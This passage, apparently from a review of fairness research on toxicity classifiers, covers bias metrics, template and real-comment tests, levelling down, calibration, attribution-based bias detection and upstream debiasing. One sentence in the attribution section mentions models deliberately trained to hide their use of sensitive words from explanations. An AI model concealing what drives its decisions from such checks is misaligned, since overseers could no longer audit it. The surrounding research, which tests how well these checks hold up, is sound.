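The template results for "gay" followed the same pattern as those for "homosexual" between the same two versions of Perspective API. Borkan and colleagues report that the BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84, while the negative average equality gap only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with the word still received higher toxicity scores than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time.

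What users notice depends on the threshold a site sets. Suppose an old classifier gives four harmless comments containing "gay" scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and a new one gives them 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Both classifiers give other harmless comments at most 0.20, and both give toxic comments without the word 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The BPSN AUC rises from 0.63 to 1.00, but the equality gap stays at its worst value, 0.5. A site that removes comments scoring above 0.62 would remove three of the four harmless comments containing "gay" with the old classifier and none with the new one. A site that holds comments scoring above 0.25 for a moderator would hold all four with either classifier, and no other harmless comments.

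Some terms did worse in the later version of Perspective API. The negative equality gap grew from 0.28 to 0.38 for "queer" and from 0.26 to 0.32 for "black", while their BPSN AUCs stayed at 0.98 or above. Part of the increase may come from lower scores for some other identity terms, because these tests compare each term with sentences containing the others.

A classifier's ranking of comments can improve while its decisions get worse for some groups. When Surana reweighted the training comments, the BPSN AUC rose for all eight identity groups. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the gap between the error rate on comments about white people and the background error rate grew from 19.9 to 21.7 percentage points, and the gap for comments about Black people grew from 16.7 to 22.8 points. The gap shrank for comments about Muslims, Christians and gay people. These error rates include missed abuse, so over-flagging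 explains only part of the change.

Reweighting lowered the scores of most harmless comments that mention white people but pushed a minority to the top of the scale. The average score fell from 0.214 to 0.129, while the share above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4% (from 1 comment to 19, since the percentages imply a total of about 183). One of the 19, which says that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people, went from 0.68 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would have wrongly removed more of these comments after debiasing, even though the BPSN AUC improved.

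Setting a separate threshold for each group didn't close the error gaps in the ordinary model either. It left the gap for white people at 19.7 points and raised the gap for Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2, because no threshold can separate toxic comments from harmless ones with equally high scores. This is a reason to publish each group's false positive rate at the thresholds platforms use, including the strict ones for automatic removal.

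### Simple test sentences overstate the improvement

The sixth version of Perspective API appears nearly free of bias on the template sentences, where its BPSN AUC was at least 0.98 for every term except "homosexual" and "gay". Borkan and colleagues then tested it and an earlier version on real comments that raters had labeled for identity. The sixth version did better for most groups on comments shorter than 100 characters, but the two versions differed much less on comments of all lengths.

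The debiasing method explains the difference. Most of the harmless texts Jigsaw added were short, so the correction may not have carried over to longer comments. The first version was also less biased on longer comments, which left less to correct. After debiasing, the bias on short comments was roughly in line with the bias overall, so a site with mostly long comments would have gained little. Jigsaw had added no harmless texts for the groups that didn't improve even on short comments, such as Black and Asian people.

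AUCs were also lower on real comments than on the templates, and they varied more between groups. A template is usually a short sentence that is plainly toxic or plainly harmless, so it is easy to classify. Real comments may be sarcastic, quote someone else or mention several groups, and their labels are less reliable, which also lowers AUCs.

Templates are still useful for finding the worst cases, since the groups with the lowest scores were largely the same in both tests. But they are a poor guide to how much bias remains. A study that uses them should also test real comments and report results for short and long ones separately, particularly if the debiasing method treats them differently.

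### Bias that moves to words nobody tests

Most tests use the same list of words as the debiasing method, so they can't detect bias in other words. Garg, Masud and colleagues showed this with a method that swaps words associated with toxicity for more general ones from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. In a collection of racist and sexist tweets, "Muslim", "woman", "Christian" and seven others became "being". "Feminist", "comedian" and three others became "someone", and six words, including "slavery" and "freedom", became "state".

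The researchers trained one classifier on the original tweets and another on the edited ones. They measured bias with pinned bias, which despite its name is unrelated to pinned AUC. It is the average of

|*p*(toxic | *t*) − *φ*|

over a list of words, where *p*(toxic | *t*) is the score of a text that consists only of the word *t*, and *φ* is a reference value. Researchers can set *φ* to the smaller of the score and 0.5, for example, so that only scores above 0.5 count as bias.

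| Words tested | Trained on original tweets | Trained on edited tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 original words | 0.027 | 0 |
| The 3 replacement words | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The edited training data no longer contained the original words, so the classifier could not learn to associate them with toxicity. But the toxic tweets were still there, now containing "being" or "someone", and the classifier associated those words with toxicity instead. A test on the original words alone would have suggested that the bias was completely gone.

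The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size, because it compares one pair of classifiers on single words. The bias of the replacement words was also smaller than the original bias. But "someone" and "state" are common in harmless comments about any subject, so even a small increase in their bias could affect many more people.

Garg, Masud and colleagues suggest adding newly collected posts that contain the replacement words. A random sample of posts with "being" should be mostly harmless, whereas posts with "Muslim" might bring in more abuse. A simpler precaution is to keep some identity terms off the debiasing list and use them only for testing. The tests would also cover any replacement words and words that often appear near the listed terms.

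### Equal error rates from a worse classifier

A gap between two groups can close because the classifier improves for one group or because it gets worse for the other. The table shows an invented classifier that over-flags comments about Muslims and three ways to bring its false positive rate (FPR) gap to zero. The test set has 200 harmless and 100 toxic comments about Muslims.

| Classifier | FPR, Muslims | FPR, others | FNR, Muslims | FNR, others |
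|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| A: lower scores for comments about Muslims | 5% | 5% | 40% | 25% |
| B: higher scores for all other comments | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| C: better recognition of harmless comments about Muslims | 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |

All three classifiers have an FPR gap of zero, but only C does what the researcher wanted. Classifier A wrongly flags 10 harmless comments about Muslims instead of 40, but misses 40 attacks instead of 10. It makes 50 mistakes in total, as the original did, so its accuracy on these comments is unchanged and doesn't reveal the extra missed attacks. Classifier B doesn't help Muslims, and it wrongly flags 15 more of every 100 harmless comments by or about everyone else.

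*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second kind of result "levelling down", meaning that a method lowers performance for better-served groups only to reduce a disparity. The paper argues that this adds avoidable harm without benefiting the worse-off group. The mistakes that B adds are avoidable, so they aren't justified by the argument that a platform shouldn't let one group bear most of the mistakes. That argument for equal error rates supports sharing mistakes that can't be avoided.

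Surana found a real case of this when measuring calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With ordinary training, the error was 0.010 on comments that mention no group and between 0.039 and 0.144 on the eight identity groups. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, left no clear gap between any identity group and the comments that mention no group. However, the error on comments that mention no group rose to 0.118, and, judging from the published figures, it also rose for seven of the eight identity groups.

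This affects whether a platform can use the scores to decide which comments need human review. With the ordinary model, sending the least confident 30% of decisions to human moderators cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. With Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as more went to moderators, because the model's confidence no longer indicated which decisions were right.

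Publishing both error rates for each group, before and after debiasing, is enough to tell A, B and C apart. Subgroup AUC is a useful further check because it doesn't change when all of a group's scores rise or fall by the same amount.

### Low attribution as proof of fairness

Low attribution on identity terms, which researchers sometimes present as evidence that a classifier ignores them, is weak evidence if training penalised the same attribution, because the model may have learned another way to use the terms. In a model like BERT, for example, the early layers can copy information about "Muslim" into the representations of neighbouring words. Later layers could then give almost no attention to "Muslim" itself, and deleting the word would still change the score. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers deliberately trained models to hide their use of sensitive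 words from attribution-based explanations.

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution can still be used to find biased decisions after this kind of training. In BERT models that they had debiased for race with different attribution penalties, they compared the attribution on each comment's identity term with individual unfairness, the change in score when the term is swapped. A high correlation means the attribution method still identifies the decisions that depend on race. The table gives the published correlations for BERT on comments about race and describes what happened in the debiased models. L2 versions measure the overall size of a word's attribution, while mean versions let positive and negative values cancel out. DeepLift compares the model's internal activity on a comment with its activity on a neutral input.

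| Attribution method | Correlation | In the debiased models |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | Still finds biased decisions |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | Still finds biased decisions |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | Still finds biased decisions |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | Still finds biased decisions |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.49 | Still finds biased decisions |
| Attention | 0.62 | Much weaker, especially after an attention penalty |
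| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | Weaker after gradient-based penalties |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | Little change, but almost no use to begin with |

Attention was among the best detectors before debiasing, so a researcher who chose it for that reason could be badly misled afterwards. Occlusion probably remains more reliable because deleting a word is similar to swapping it for another.

Even the reliable methods only show which of a model's decisions are more biased than others. Wang and colleagues think this is why their results are more encouraging than those of an earlier study, which looked only at the size of the attributions.

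Explanations that look convincing can also mislead people. In a small study, annotators used explanations to judge how much each of 48 decisions relied on racial bias. Their judgements had a correlation of only 0.12 with individual unfairness when they used gradient times input (L2), the method they found easiest to interpret, compared with 0.43 when they used occlusion without direction.

Asking a language model whether a decision was biased didn't work well either. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 decisions as biased, and their average individual unfairness was 0.065 out of 100, compared with 2.59 for the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better, with an average of 4.42 for the 399 decisions it labeled as biased and 2.35 for the others. Swapping the identity term and measuring the change avoids all of these problems. Researchers who use attribution as a check should choose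 a different kind from the one in the training penalty.

### Weaker associations and fairer performance

A debiasing method can also get credit for weakening a language model's stereotypes before anyone trains the model to detect toxicity. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that weakening stereotypes need not make the model fairer. They define association bias as systematic differences in how a model represents words for different groups, such as linking "doctor" more closely to "man" than to "woman". They define fairness as the model working equally well for users from each group.

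Cabello and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary country where southerners use "northern" as a complaint and northerners never use the word. A classifier that detects negative remarks therefore learns that "northern" is negative. If a researcher removes that association, the classifier misses some of the southerners' complaints and works no better for northerners, because their texts don't contain the word. Removing it would help northerners only if they used the word more than other people do, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the In-Group Affinity Assumption, and cite studies in which people often talk more about other groups than about their own. They accept reclaimed slurs as an exception.

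Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 language models using three measures of the association between gender and 60 occupations, and two measures of fairness based on how well the models' guesses for missing words matched those of men and women. The association scores didn't predict the fairness scores. RoBERTa-base had one of the strongest associations by one measure, but the smallest difference between men and women by one fairness measure. This evidence is limited because the three association measures often disagreed, and the researchers report only the direction of each correlation, not its strength.

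Their argument also concerns the people who use a model, whereas over-flagging usually concerns the texts that mention a group. Weakening the association between "gay" and toxicity in the finished classifier can therefore reduce over-flagging, whoever wrote the comments. It is less clear whether weakening it in the language model beforehand helps.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) had RoBERTa complete sentences such as "the gay person is ..." and measured how negative the suggested words were. Groups with more negative associations tended to have higher false positive rates after the model was trained to detect toxicity in the Wikipedia comments (correlation 0.59). But when they changed the associations before that training, by adding random noise or removing the directions linked to bias, the false positive rates hardly changed. Noise reduced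 the median bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew.

The training comments explain most of the correlation. In a regression, the false positive rate was about 3.7% higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in negative associations, and about 6.3% higher with a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions. RoBERTa and the toxicity dataset probably reflect the same prejudices from the internet, so the two kinds of bias appeared together without one causing much of the other.

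Elsafoury and Katsigiannis, however, found that higher scores on one measure of stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs, consistently correlated with larger gaps between groups in toxicity classification when the test set contained the same comments about every group. They found no consistent correlation on the original test comments, and they suspect that earlier studies missed the connection because their test sets were unbalanced. But a second stereotype measure correlated with smaller gaps and a third had no consistent relation, so the result depends heavily on the measure.

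*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method that first trains a language model with a bias penalty on a task such as hate speech detection, then discards the final layer and trains the model on another task without the penalty. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that the first stage can reduce bias in the later task, and they consider this compatible with their own results. The first stage changes how the model handles identity terms in a real classification task, which may last better than a change to its general associations.

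The most favourable results come from newer models and other kinds of decision. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. The models' decisions about credit, employment and income then became fairer in most settings, with no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers chose among versions of each model by accuracy alone, so the fairness gains did not come from selecting the fairest versions. However, the data were tables of personal details, and the only attribute tested was binary gender.

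Whether weaker associations help may therefore depend on what the model learns in later training. For toxicity detection, a lower stereotype score is a reason to test the finished classifier on harmless comments about each group, but it can't replace that test.
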